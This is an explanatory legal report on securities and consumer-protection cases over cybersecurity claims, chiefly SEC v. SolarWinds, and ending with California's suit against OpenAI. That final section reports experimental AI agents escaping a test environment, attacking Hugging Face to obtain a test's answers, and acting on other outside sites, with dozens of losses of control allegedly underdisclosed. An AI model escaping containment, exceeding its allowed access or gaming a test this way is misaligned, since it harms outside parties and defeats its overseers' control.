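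Engelmayer based his ruling about the Security Statement mainly on the allegations about access controls and passwords. SolarWinds had told the public that employees got only the access they needed. The SEC alleged that the company had routinely given staff administrator rights they did not need and had left the VPN problem unfixed for years. Engelmayer thought that if this was true, many of the claims in the Security Statement were false.

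SolarWinds objected that it had written the page for customers, not investors. Engelmayer answered that investors could read a public website too, so the page was part of the total mix of information available to them. His answer also makes commercial sense, because a software company's value depends on its sales, and investors therefore have good reason to care what it promises customers. If securities fraud law covered only documents addressed to investors, a company could escape it by lying on its website and saying little in its securities filings.

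SolarWinds' line of business also helped the SEC on materiality. Poor access controls might not have been material at a restaurant chain, but SolarWinds sold software that ran deep inside the networks of government agencies and large companies, many of which cared a great deal about security. Engelmayer therefore readily concluded that a reasonable investor would want to know if the company's basic access controls were poor.

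The SEC also had to plead scienter. Jenner & Block's *Takeaways from SEC v. SolarWinds Motion to Dismiss Hearing* reports that the lawyers argued in May 2024 over whether the court should look only at Brown's state of mind or also at what other employees knew. Engelmayer found the allegations about Brown sufficient because Brown had allegedly given and received presentations about the weaknesses while he promoted the page to customers. Courts generally attribute a senior executive's knowledge to the company when he speaks for it, so the fraud claims over the page went ahead against both defendants.

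The SEC alleged that Brown was primarily responsible for creating the page, but Morrison Foerster's *The SEC Backs Down in Landmark Cybersecurity Enforcement Case Against SolarWinds* reports that he did not draft it. Both could be partly true, since an executive can commission and approve a page that somebody else writes.

### Blog posts and podcasts

Brown and SolarWinds had also praised the company's security in blog posts, podcasts and press releases. They wrote, for example, that SolarWinds placed a premium on the security of its products and had sound security processes behind everything it did. Engelmayer held that such statements were puffery.

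The Security Statement differs in that its claims could be checked. An auditor can examine whether employees have more access than their jobs require. Testing whether a company places a "premium" on security is much harder, because a company with bad security might sincerely value it and be failing at it.

This leaves a gap in the law's protection. The SEC alleged that Brown knew about serious weaknesses while he was publicly praising the company's security. Under Engelmayer's reasoning, the praise is not fraud even if that is true, because it is too vague to be false. A company could therefore make itself safer from the SEC by replacing a detailed security page with a few sentences of general praise. Customers may limit this, since a bank choosing network software will probably want to know about passwords and access before it signs.

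### The risk warning and the first days after the attack

Public companies must describe the main risks to their business in passages called risk factors. SolarWinds warned in its registration statement and later reports that its systems were vulnerable to cyberattacks, including by nation states, and that an attack could cost it revenue and damage its reputation. The SEC argued that this warning was boilerplate any software company could have used, and that SolarWinds knew of specific weaknesses that made an attack more likely.

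Engelmayer thought SolarWinds had warned investors starkly enough by telling them that sophisticated attackers might get past its defences and that the consequences could be severe. He did not think it also had to list its specific weaknesses, partly because hackers can read securities filings. For example, a public company that disclosed that its VPN accepted devices it did not control would be giving useful information to attackers as well as investors.

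The SEC also argued that SolarWinds should have updated the warning after the reports from the US Trustee Program and Palo Alto. Engelmayer did not accept that these incidents had made the existing warning misleading. A company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true, but in 2020 SolarWinds had two incidents, several months apart, and had not found their cause. The incidents look far more alarming to a reader who knows about Sunburst, and Engelmayer faulted the SEC more than once for relying on hindsight.

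This part of the ruling differs from the decision on the Security Statement, although the same weaknesses lay behind both claims, because SolarWinds had said different things in each place. Its website claimed particular protections, a claim that would be false if those protections were missing. Its filings warned that its protections might fail, which could be true even if they were weak.

SolarWinds reported the attack to investors on 14 December 2020 on Form 8-K, which public companies use to announce important events. It wrote that the code could let an attacker compromise a customer's server, and that it was still investigating whether anyone had exploited the code. It also said that fewer than 18,000 customers might have installed the affected software. Orion products brought in about 45 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of that year.

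The SEC objected to the words "could potentially" because, it alleged, SolarWinds already knew that attackers had used the code against at least three customers (FireEye, Palo Alto and the US Trustee Program). Engelmayer held that leaving out these incidents did not make the filing misleading, given its full contents and when the company wrote it. SolarWinds had known about the malicious code for only two days, and it told investors that an attack had reached its most important product and might affect thousands of customers. The phrase does look misleadingly mild on its own if the company had connected the earlier incidents to the code, but the fall in the share price suggests that investors understood the news was bad.

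### Can weak security itself break securities law?

The SEC also accused SolarWinds of violating Section 13(b)(2)(B) of the Securities Exchange Act, a claim that did not depend on a false statement. The section requires public companies to keep "internal accounting controls" that give reasonable assurance, among other things, that people get access to the company's assets only with management's authorisation. The SEC reasoned that SolarWinds' source code, databases and products were among its most valuable assets, so the passwords and VPN settings that protected them were accounting controls.

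Engelmayer rejected this argument, which would have let the SEC punish a public company for weak security even if the company had described it honestly. The rest of the provision covers tasks such as recording transactions, preparing financial statements and comparing a company's recorded assets with its actual ones. Congress passed it in 1977, after investigators discovered that companies had been hiding bribes and secret funds in false accounts. Engelmayer concluded that "accounting" meant financial accounting, which did not include the kind of cybersecurity controls the SEC described.

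The judge also considered what else the SEC could regulate under its reading. Background checks for night guards and padlocks on storage sheds also protect a company's assets, so the agency could have claimed power over them. It might even have regulated safety at water parks, since an accident would harm the park's goodwill, which is also an asset. His ruling arguably still allows a claim about a system that feeds directly into the accounts. If weak logins let employees alter sales records, for instance, the problem would involve both cybersecurity and accounting.

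A separate rule, 13a-15, requires companies to have disclosure controls, which are procedures that get important information to the managers who decide what to tell investors. SolarWinds' plan called for staff to rate security incidents by severity and report the serious ones to top executives. Staff rated the Trustee Program and Palo Alto incidents as minor, so they reported neither to the executives. The SEC argued that they should have reported the Palo Alto incident, because by then staff had seen signs of the same problem at two customers.

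Engelmayer accepted that the staff might have rated the incidents wrongly, but the rule requires a reasonable system, not perfect judgement. The SEC had not identified a flaw in the plan's design or shown that staff often misapplied it. Two errors, which might not have been apparent at the time, were not enough to show that the system was unreasonable. The SEC would presumably have had a stronger claim against a company that did not follow its plan.

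### From summary judgment to dismissal

After the ruling, both sides gathered documents and questioned witnesses under oath. On 25 April 2025 SolarWinds and Brown asked for summary judgment. They said the suit had "devolved into a face-saving exercise" (quoted in Perera, 2025, *SolarWinds Seeks Final Win Over SEC's 'Face-Saving' Case*).

The defendants' best argument was that the Security Statement was true. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that the SEC agreed, in a joint statement of undisputed facts, that SolarWinds had used the NIST framework, assigned access by role, enforced password complexity and tested its software for security flaws during the period in question. SolarWinds argued that the SEC "now admits that SolarWinds routinely implemented each of the challenged policies", according to MLex's *SolarWinds moves for judgment against US SEC claims over cyberattack* (2025).

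This was a serious problem for the SEC, though perhaps not a fatal one. A company can have a process for granting access by role and still give too many people administrator rights. The two sides partly disagreed about how to read a general description. A statement that SolarWinds enforced complex passwords could mean that it did so on every system or that this was its normal practice. An SPRS score has published scoring rules that resolve this kind of ambiguity, but SolarWinds' web page had none. A reasonable investor would probably have expected a few exceptions, so the SEC would have had to prove that they were widespread.

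One of the SEC's witnesses would have been little help with that. A former marketing employee had publicly claimed to have warned SolarWinds about its security. Sean Berkowitz, a lawyer for the company, said in *Litigators of the (Past) Week* (Todd, 2025) that he had shown this witness document after document that contradicted the claims. He then asked whether the witness had lacked enough information to make them. "This is becoming very apparent, yes," the witness replied. Berkowitz had reason to pick his best moment for the interview, but the answer is striking. Most of the whistleblowers in the cases against contractors had worked much closer to the systems they complained about.

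The defendants also argued that a technical page for customers did not matter to investors, although Engelmayer had already held that it could. Morrison Foerster thought proving the defendants' state of mind would be particularly hard, because SolarWinds had posted the page when it had no public investors. But the page was still up after October 2018, when investors could buy the shares, and the SEC could win part of its case by proving only negligence.

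Brown had told colleagues that the company's critical assets were in a "very vulnerable" state, and the defence described some of his language as exaggeration. The SEC opposed SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment in June 2025. It argued that a jury should decide whether to believe a defendant who explains away "his own incriminating words as 'hyperbole,'" according to MLex's *US SEC opposes SolarWinds' motion for summary judgment* (2025).

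Engelmayer never ruled on the motion. He had scheduled a hearing for 22 July, but on 2 July the parties told him they had agreed in principle to settle and asked him to pause the case, as Bloomberg Government's *SEC Reaches Settlement With SolarWinds Over Sunburst Breach* (2025) reports. The SEC's commissioners still had to approve the deal, and no settlement followed. On 20 November 2025 the parties filed an agreement to dismiss the case. SolarWinds and Brown paid nothing and admitted nothing, but in return for the dismissal they gave up any claims they might have had against the government over the litigation.

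The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the SEC cannot sue SolarWinds or Brown again over the conduct in the amended complaint. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion that "does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position on any other case", and gives no further reason.

Berkowitz's colleague Serrin Turner attributed the outcome to the SEC's concessions about the facts. Holland & Knight's *Settlement Alert* (2025) connects the July agreement with the enforcement approach of Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair four days before SolarWinds filed its motion. Both explanations are plausible and compatible, since new leaders would find it easier to drop their predecessors' case if the evidence had turned out weaker than expected. Either way, the dismissal is not a finding that the Security Statement was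 accurate.

### How much authority the ruling has

Engelmayer's opinion does not bind other judges. The Supreme Court noted in *Camreta v. Greene* (2011) that a federal trial judge's decision is not binding precedent even on the same judge in a different case. Other judges may follow the opinion if it persuades them, and lawyers will probably keep citing it because it is long and detailed.

The judge dismissed the accounting-controls claim even though he assumed that all of the SEC's alleged facts were true, so better evidence would not have saved it. Another judge who agrees with his reading of the statute could reject a similar claim at the start of a case. He allowed the claim about the Security Statement, but that decision means only that the page would have been fraudulent if the SEC had proved its allegations. After 2025, it is doubtful that the SEC could have proved all of them.

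Engelmayer held that a specific claim about security on a customer web page can support a securities fraud case. That holding does not depend on what happened at SolarWinds, and the SEC's later agreement to end the case did not undo it. No appeals court reviewed any part of the opinion. By agreeing to end the case, the SEC in effect gave up its chance to challenge the accounting-controls ruling, and SolarWinds gave up its chance to challenge the web page ruling. A future SEC could try either argument before another judge. Private investors can also use the reasoning about the web page, and some had already sued SolarWinds.

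### Does the threat of fraud charges stop people writing down weaknesses?

Security chiefs objected to the case more strongly than almost anyone else. Their work consists largely of finding problems, describing them to colleagues and asking for money to fix them, and the SEC had built its case from internal messages of this kind. If an engineer's warning about a VPN can become evidence of fraud, the engineer may mention the problem only by phone, or describe it so mildly that nobody acts on it. The company's security would then get worse.

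Briefs supporting SolarWinds' motion to dismiss came from software industry groups, security chiefs and their associations, the US Chamber of Commerce together with the Business Roundtable, and former government officials. One of those officials had led the SEC's cyber enforcement. Turner told Todd that the briefs explained how the SEC's theories could disrupt and distort companies' security work.

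The SEC said publicly that SolarWinds' offence lay in what it told investors. Tech Newsday's *SolarWinds allegedly misled public on its security before Sunburst cyberattack* (2023) reports that Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, said the company and Brown had "engaged in a campaign to paint a false picture" of its security instead of addressing the weaknesses. On this view, a frank internal memo is a legal risk only when the company is telling the public the opposite. The SEC argued in 2025 that a jury could judge messages that might be exaggerated or out of context.

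In principle, the SEC is right to use internal messages as evidence. They are usually the best evidence of scienter, as Aerojet employees' emails about their audit were for Markus. If courts ignored them, a company whose systems outsiders couldn't inspect could lie about its security with almost no risk.

But the objection holds even if courts would eventually reach the right answer. Brown spent more than two years as a defendant in a fraud case before the SEC dropped it, and Turner said Brown had a heart attack on the day he learned of the charges. SolarWinds paid his legal bills, which not every employer would do. A security chief who saw this might reasonably become more careful about what he put in writing, even if he was confident that a jury would clear him. Exaggeration is also a problem with this kind of evidence. Someone asking for a bigger budget has a reason to make the risks sound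 as bad as possible, so a slide written for that purpose may be a poor guide to what its author believed.

There is little evidence of how common such caution has become. Turner said he had worked with companies on ways for their lawyers to supervise what security staff write, although he warned against taking this too far. He is hardly neutral, but he was describing his own work, and the security chiefs had predicted this kind of change.

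Engelmayer reduced the danger when he dismissed most of the SEC's claims, but he did not remove it. An internal warning could no longer turn a general risk factor or an upbeat podcast into fraud, but it could still be used against a specific public statement. A company can deal with that danger by correcting the statement, without asking its engineers to write less. SolarWinds managers could have corrected the web page when they learned from the January 2018 email that the company did not do everything it had described.

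## Other securities cases over security disclosures

The SEC's claims against SolarWinds mostly concerned what the company had said before anyone discovered the Sunburst attack. On 22 October 2024, three months after Engelmayer dismissed most of those claims, the agency announced settlements with four technology companies, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast, over what they had told investors after the attack reached them. The companies agreed to pay nearly $7 million in total and neither admitted nor denied the SEC's findings, according to Miller Nash's *Cybersecurity Transparency Under Fire*.

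### Four accounts of the same attack

The law firm summaries *SEC Charges Four Companies Impacted by Data Breach with Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (Cleary Gottlieb) and *Key Takeaways from Recent SEC Cybersecurity Enforcement Actions* (Jenner & Block) compare the companies' statements with the SEC's findings, which no court reviewed.

| Company | Penalty | What it told investors | What the SEC said it knew |
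|---|---|---|---|
| Unisys | $4M | Cyberattacks were a risk that could harm the company | Two intrusions had already happened, and gigabytes of data had left its network |
| Avaya | $1M | The attacker had read a "limited number" of its emails | The attacker had also opened at least 145 files in its cloud storage |
| Check Point | $995,000 | Intrusions were a risk, which it described in generic terms | The attack had reached its own network |
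| Mimecast | $990,000 | The attacker had taken some of its source code | What kind of code it was, and how many encrypted customer credentials the attacker had reached |

All four companies sold information technology to governments and large businesses. The SEC reasoned, much as Engelmayer had about SolarWinds, that news of a break-in would affect their reputations and ability to keep customers.

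Avaya and Mimecast had announced the attack but left out details that the SEC considered important. Unisys and Check Point had not updated the risk warnings in their filings. Unisys paid about four times as much as any of the others and was the only one the SEC also charged with poor disclosure controls.

The SEC charged Unisys under the two parts of Section 17(a) that require only negligence, so it did not have to show that anyone there meant to deceive investors.

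### When "could" is misleading

The SEC's theory against Unisys was that a company misleads investors if it describes a risk as hypothetical after the risk has come true. Jorge Tenreiro, then the acting head of the SEC's crypto and cyber unit, said that the law forbids half-truths and that "there is no exception for statements in risk-factor disclosures", as Cooley PubCo (2024) reports. The SEC had used the same theory in a 2021 settlement with the education company Pearson, which had told investors that a data privacy incident "could result" in a major breach after it had already had one, according to Israel Desks' *December Edition 2025* (2025).

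Suppose Tarn is a public company and warns in its annual report that hackers could steal its customers' records. If hackers had already stolen half of those records, the warning is literally true but misleads investors. The case is harder if an intruder had only read one engineer's mailbox, because Tarn could argue that it warned of a serious theft and none had happened. Much therefore depends on exactly which event the company said could happen.

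Appeals courts disagree on when a company misleads investors by describing a risk as hypothetical after it has already occurred. Facebook warned investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it allegedly knew that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. Facebook argued that the harm to its business had not yet happened. The federal appeals court in San Francisco let the investors' claim proceed in 2023. The appeals court in Cincinnati had earlier taken a narrower view, reasoning that investors are unlikely to read a warning about future harm as a description of the present. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the case.

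Engelmayer had rejected a similar claim against SolarWinds, but the SEC's facts against Unisys were stronger. SolarWinds had not found the cause of its two incidents, whereas Unisys, according to the SEC, knew that intruders had got in twice and taken data. The case against Check Point looks weaker, because a company can describe intrusions in general terms without implying that it has never had one.

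Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, dissented from all four settlements. They thought the SEC should treat companies hit by cyberattacks as crime victims, and accused it of judging the disclosures with hindsight. In their view, the SEC had faulted Avaya and Mimecast for omitting details that would not have mattered to investors, such as the percentage of certain source code the attacker took from Mimecast. They also predicted that companies afraid of similar charges would disclose so many trivial incidents that the serious ones would be harder to notice.

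The objection about detail is persuasive for Avaya, since the number of files means little unless investors know what was in them. It is less persuasive for Mimecast, which sells email security, because customers who learn that an attacker has its code and their encrypted credentials may well look for another supplier. It hardly applies to Unisys, whose investors did not even know that a break-in had occurred. Uyeda became the SEC's acting chair in January 2025, and he and Peirce, the two dissenters, then made up a majority of the three remaining commissioners.

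### The 2023 disclosure rules

The four companies made their statements before the SEC had any rule specifically requiring public companies to report cyberattacks. In July 2023, the SEC adopted Item 1.05 of Form 8-K, which covers individual incidents, and Item 106 of Regulation S-K, which covers a company's general approach to security.

Under Item 1.05, a company must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company must describe the material aspects of the incident's nature, scope and timing, and the material effect it has had or is reasonably likely to have on the company. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response. It may delay the report if the US attorney general determines that disclosure would seriously endanger national security or public safety.

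The four business days start when the company decides that the incident is material. If Tarn discovers an intrusion on Monday 2 March 2026 and concludes on Thursday 12 March that it is material, the report is due on Wednesday 18 March. Tarn must reach its conclusion "without unreasonable delay", but that phrase is open to argument, and a company that never concludes that an incident is material never has to file.

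Item 106 requires disclosure every year, even if a company has had no cybersecurity incident. Davis Polk's *Your 2025 Form 10-K roadmap* explains that a company must describe its processes for identifying and managing cybersecurity risks, how its board oversees those risks, and management's role and expertise. It must also disclose whether such risks have materially affected it or are reasonably likely to.

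Item 106 creates a yearly statement about security addressed directly to investors. SolarWinds had argued that it wrote its web page for customers, but a company cannot make that argument about an annual report. The item does not require any particular protection, so a company that never tested its defences could comply by describing its processes accurately. A company can also comply with fairly general language, which is hard to prove false.

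Both rules appear to remain in force in late 2026. Covington's *Preparing for the 2026 Reporting Season in an Evolving Regulatory Landscape* (2025) says the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, has signalled scepticism about whether the first of them, Item 1.05, is useful or necessary, and predicts that SEC staff will pay it less attention. Banking groups petitioned the SEC in 2025 to rescind the item, arguing among other things that criminals use it to put pressure on their victims. In November 2023, before the rule had taken effect, a ransomware gang said it had reported the software company MeridianLink to the SEC for not disclosing the gang's attack.

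In April 2026 five financial trade associations asked the SEC to rescind both rules. As an alternative, they asked it to narrow the rules considerably and protect companies from liability for forward-looking statements about cybersecurity (Gharia, 2026, *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter*). In the letter, available from SIFMA (2026), one of the five, they also ask for the same changes for foreign companies that report to the SEC. The protection would matter most for statements about plans. If Tarn wrote that it would introduce multi-factor authentication by June and then didn't, investors would find it harder to sue. The protection would not normally cover a false claim that Tarn already used it, because that is a statement about the present.

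The associations were responding to a review of Regulation S-K as a whole. JD Supra's *SEC Proposes Comprehensive Reform Of Regulation S-K* says the review aims to put material information first and avoid immaterial disclosures. The review has begun to produce formal proposals, but the SEC's *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), published that November, does not list Item 106 among the provisions to be amended. The SEC does not seem to have formally proposed repealing either cybersecurity rule.

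A different proposal could affect them indirectly. In May 2026 the SEC proposed letting public companies report to investors twice a year instead of every quarter, according to GableGotwals' *A Summary of the SEC's Avalanche of Regulatory Proposals*. Companies update their risk warnings in quarterly reports. With fewer reports, investors would depend more on Item 1.05 to learn of an attack promptly, so repealing it as well would leave a larger gap in disclosure.

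### What private investors have to plead

Shareholders sued SolarWinds within weeks of the Sunburst announcement, almost three years before the SEC did. Their class action covered people who bought shares between 18 October 2018 and 17 December 2020. The defendants were the company, its former chief executive Kevin Thompson, Timothy Brown, and the private equity firms Silver Lake and Thoma Bravo, which the investors said controlled SolarWinds. Bloomberg Law's *SolarWinds $26 Million Investor Deal Warrants Nod, Court Told* (2022) reports the central allegation that SolarWinds misled investors about its security practices and that its shares fell when it disclosed the attack.

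Investors who sue over security disclosures face obstacles that the SEC does not. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, they must identify each misleading statement and explain why it was misleading. They must also plead facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. The Supreme Court held in *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007) that this inference must be at least as compelling as any innocent explanation. Investors generally can't demand the company's internal documents until their case survives a motion to dismiss, so they need former employees, leaks or public records to show what managers knew.

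The SolarWinds investors overcame these obstacles in March 2022, when Judge Robert Pitman of the federal court in Austin let the core of their case go ahead. They had specific claims from the Security Statement and public evidence against those claims, including the exposed password "solarwinds123". On scienter, Pitman found that Brown's responsibility for security and the problems the investors described were enough to infer that he had been at least severely reckless.

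The parties then settled for $26 million, and the court approved the deal on 28 July 2023, according to *New York City District Council of Carpenters Pension Fund v. SolarWinds*, a case summary by the investors' lawyers, BLB&G. The defendants continued to deny all wrongdoing, according to the notice BLB&G sent to the class. SolarWinds' insurers agreed to pay the settlement, FedScoop reports.

The shareholders recovered $26 million over some of the same statements for which the SEC later recovered nothing. Settling early may have helped them, because they might later have faced the same evidence problems that weakened the SEC's case in 2025. Because the insurers paid, the settlement probably cost SolarWinds much less than $26 million, which makes it a weaker deterrent.

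Investors who sued the hotel company Marriott failed to show that it had made a false statement. Marriott bought the Starwood hotel group in 2016 and announced two years later that hackers had been inside Starwood's reservation system since 2014. The breach exposed hundreds of millions of guest records. The investors challenged dozens of statements, including one that protecting customers' data was critical to the company. In April 2022 the federal appeals court in Richmond, Virginia, upheld the dismissal of their suit. It reasoned that poor security at Starwood did not contradict what Marriott had said, because a company can consider data protection critical and still do it badly. The court also concluded that Marriott's risk warnings did not mislead investors and that the law did not require it to say more about its weaknesses.

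Marriott's breach was enormous, but its investors could not point to a statement as specific as SolarWinds' claim that employees got only the access they needed. The outcome therefore gives companies that want to avoid private suits the same reason to be vague as Engelmayer's ruling on podcasts and blog posts does.

### The SEC's priorities since 2025

In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the SEC settled a cybersecurity case against Ashford, a company that advises hotel owners. Ashford had told investors that it had found no exposure of customer information in a 2023 ransomware attack. The SEC alleged the hackers had taken sensitive data about thousands of hotel guests. Ashford agreed to pay about $115,000 without admitting the allegations.

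The SEC appears to have brought few such cases since then, at least against public companies. According to Cornerstone Research's *SEC Enforcement Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries in 1H FY 2026*, it brought only three actions with allegations about a company's reporting and disclosure between October 2025 and March 2026. That count includes disclosures on every subject, so at most three of the actions concerned cybersecurity, and quite possibly none did.

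SEC enforcement has also shrunk overall. The agency filed 583 actions in fiscal 2024, 456 in fiscal 2025 and 348 in fiscal 2026, a fall of about 40 percent in two years, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The enforcement division lost hundreds of employees over roughly the same period, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. David Woodcock, who became its director in May 2026, has said he does not measure success by the number of cases. His priorities are fraud, market manipulation, insider trading, false financial reporting and abuses of investors' trust, with particular attention to retail investors.

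A lie about security could fall under "fraud", but Woodcock's list does not mention it separately. The SEC still brings cases under Regulation S-P and Regulation S-ID, which require brokers, investment advisers and similar firms to protect customers' information and guard against identity theft. Under those rules, the SEC can penalize a firm for weak security even if it made no false statement, but the rules do not apply to an ordinary software company.

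The SEC has shown more interest in exaggerated claims about artificial intelligence, often called "AI washing". In February 2025 it formed a Cyber and Emerging Technologies Unit, which covers both AI washing and cybersecurity, according to Morrison Foerster's *Key Takeaways from the SEC's FY 2025 Enforcement Results*. The month before, it settled with Presto Automation, a listed company that sold a voice ordering system for drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had claimed its product eliminated the need for human order-takers, when people had to step in on most orders. Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no penalty.

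In April 2025 the SEC sued Albert Saniger, the founder of a private start-up called Nate, and federal prosecutors charged him with fraud the same day. He had allegedly raised more than $42 million by telling investors that Nate's shopping app used AI to complete purchases, when contract workers overseas completed them by hand. The case is a useful comparison for Tarn's slides because Nate had no publicly traded shares and the alleged lie was a specific claim about how a technical system worked, which investors could not easily check. The SEC could use the same law against a false claim about multi-factor authentication, though it would still have to show that the claim was material.

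Woodcock said in October 2026 that the SEC was examining AI companies' disclosures and that "enforcement will be present" where they fail to give investors accurate material information (Prentice, 2026, *US SEC's top cop says agency is monitoring AI corporate disclosures*). The interview dealt mainly with investors' fears of an AI bubble and circular deals between technology companies. Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures* adds that the agency is looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly. Neither subject is security, but SEC staff who read an AI company's filings closely for other false statements might also find false statements about its security.

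### Who can act if the SEC does not

An insider who reports a securities violation has less control over the case than a relator under the FCA. If the SEC decides not to sue, the whistleblower cannot pursue the case alone the way Markus did against Aerojet. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of what it collects when the penalties and repayments exceed $1 million, and it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people in fiscal 2026, according to WilmerHale. But of the four settlements in October 2024, only Unisys's was large enough to qualify for an award.

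Shareholders can sue without the SEC's permission, but only after they have suffered a loss. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges, as they did against Saniger, but they must prove deliberate fraud beyond a reasonable doubt. The SEC generally has five years to seek penalties, so a false statement made in 2026 could lead to a case in 2030 under a different administration.

New York's attorney general can sue for securities fraud under the state's Martin Act of 1921 without proving scienter, which is the hardest part of many federal cases. The state's financial regulator requires banks, insurers and other licensed firms to file a yearly statement on their compliance with its cybersecurity rules, and has fined firms that falsely certified compliance. State attorneys general can also use consumer-protection laws, which generally do not require them to show that a share price fell or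 that the company had investors.

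## California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, under the state's consumer-protection law on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it tests its most advanced AI models. The case, *People v. OpenAI*, began with a cyberattack on another company by OpenAI's own AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks with little human direction.

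OpenAI already faced suits from at least eight states over harm its chatbot allegedly did to users, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). California's suit concerns models not yet available to the public and what OpenAI told people about its control over them.

### What happened in July

OpenAI has acknowledged the outline of the attack. In July 2026, while it was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models, agents running on those models left a test environment that should have kept them off the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The attack lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face's logs record roughly 17,600 actions by the attackers between 9 and 13 July, and the state counts about 700 agents, according to EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction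 Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026).

Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that they gained access to five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. In a 26 August report, it acknowledged that the models had also compromised parts of its own research systems.

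The two sides disagree about whether OpenAI should have foreseen the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped in the weeks before it. The state also alleges that in May and June agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public library of software code, and made about 17,000 edits to the website DseWiki. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

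OpenAI also told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state alleges that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

### The Unfair Competition Law

Bonta's main claim rests on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which forbids any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. The state can win by proving any one of the three. "Fraudulent" has a wider meaning here than in most fraud law. The state must show that a statement was likely to deceive members of the public, but it does not have to prove scienter, such as an intent to deceive, or show that anyone relied on the statement or lost money.

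Suppose California sued Tarn, the hypothetical software company, over the sentence on its web page about using multi-factor authentication everywhere. The state could win if the sentence was likely to mislead the hospitals and banks that read it, even if Tarn had no federal contract, its founders owned all its shares, and its managers sincerely believed the sentence. Neither the FCA nor Rule 10b-5 would cover such a case.

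A practice can be "unfair" without involving a false statement. California courts have used several tests for unfairness, including one that weighs a practice's harm against its usefulness. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary of the complaint on the forum LessWrong, reports that the state calls it unfair to develop highly capable models without safeguards that match the risk. A practice is "unlawful" if it breaks another law, and the state cites public nuisance law.

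Vinyas also lists a more unusual claim, that the agents' deception of other companies' systems counts as a fraudulent practice by OpenAI. To accept this, a judge would have to treat something OpenAI's software did against its instructions as OpenAI's business practice, and decide whether fooling a computer is the same as deceiving the public. The state can win without this claim, since it also accuses OpenAI of misleading people directly.

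Private parties can also sue under the UCL, but only if they have lost money or property. Four nonprofits filed such a suit, dated 12 November 2026, against OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX. They will probably face an early dispute over their right to sue, which Bonta avoids because the state does not have to show a loss of its own. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) takes almost the opposite approach to Bonta's. The nonprofits argue that the companies have been frank about the dangers of their technology and that a court should believe them and stop the harm.

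### Public nuisance

The second legal theory, public nuisance, is much older. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance as, among other things, anything that is harmful to health or interferes with the comfortable enjoyment of life or property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once, as smoke from a factory might. The state must show that the defendant caused the interference and that the interference is substantial and unreasonable.

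California governments have used this theory against products as well as factories, with mixed results. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court largely upheld a ruling against three companies over lead paint that sellers had promoted for homes despite knowing it was dangerous. The companies later settled for $305 million. In 2021, an Orange County judge rejected a nuisance claim against opioid manufacturers, partly because the local governments had not shown that misleading marketing caused medically inappropriate prescriptions.

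OpenAI could argue that its agents harmed a few identifiable organisations, which can sue for themselves, rather than a right that the public shares. It could add that it has since strengthened its safeguards, leaving nothing to abate. The state answers that anyone with an internet-connected computer is exposed to the next escape. Attorney General Bonta's announcement, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. The state's case may be stronger if a fair number of the 80 losses of control reached outsiders, because they would then look more like a continuing danger than a single attack on one company would.

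The nuisance claim does not depend on what OpenAI told anyone, so the state could have brought it even if the company had published an accurate warning that its test environment was leaky. The claim therefore goes further than the federal cases, in which an honest description of weak security was a defence. A win on this claim would establish that OpenAI's testing was dangerous, but not that its self-reports were false.

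### What the state wants

Bonta has asked the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, abate the nuisance, return any money or property it obtained improperly, and surrender the profits from the alleged violations. The civil penalty is $2,500 for each violation of the UCL by each defendant. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation. In an earlier complaint against the carmaker Hyundai, the California Attorney General described UCL penalties as mandatory for each act of unfair competition, though a judge may set a lower amount.

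The total penalty depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control counted as one violation by each defendant, the state could collect at most $400,000. If the court instead counted every customer who received a misleading assurance, and there were a million of them, the maximum would be $5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties against Johnson & Johnson for roughly 240,000 violations in its misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 each, for a total of about $302 million.

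### Which assurances could be false

The deception claim raises the question that decided much of the SolarWinds case: whether a statement about security is specific enough to be false or is only puffery. California courts make a similar distinction. In *Consumer Advocates v. EchoStar* (2003), an appeals court treated a satellite television company's promise of "crystal clear" pictures as puffery, but its promise of 50 channels as a factual claim that could be false.

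The introduction to Bonta's complaint paraphrases OpenAI's assurances, but a judge will look at the company's exact words, so the judgements in the last column of this table are provisional. The second column lists unproven allegations.

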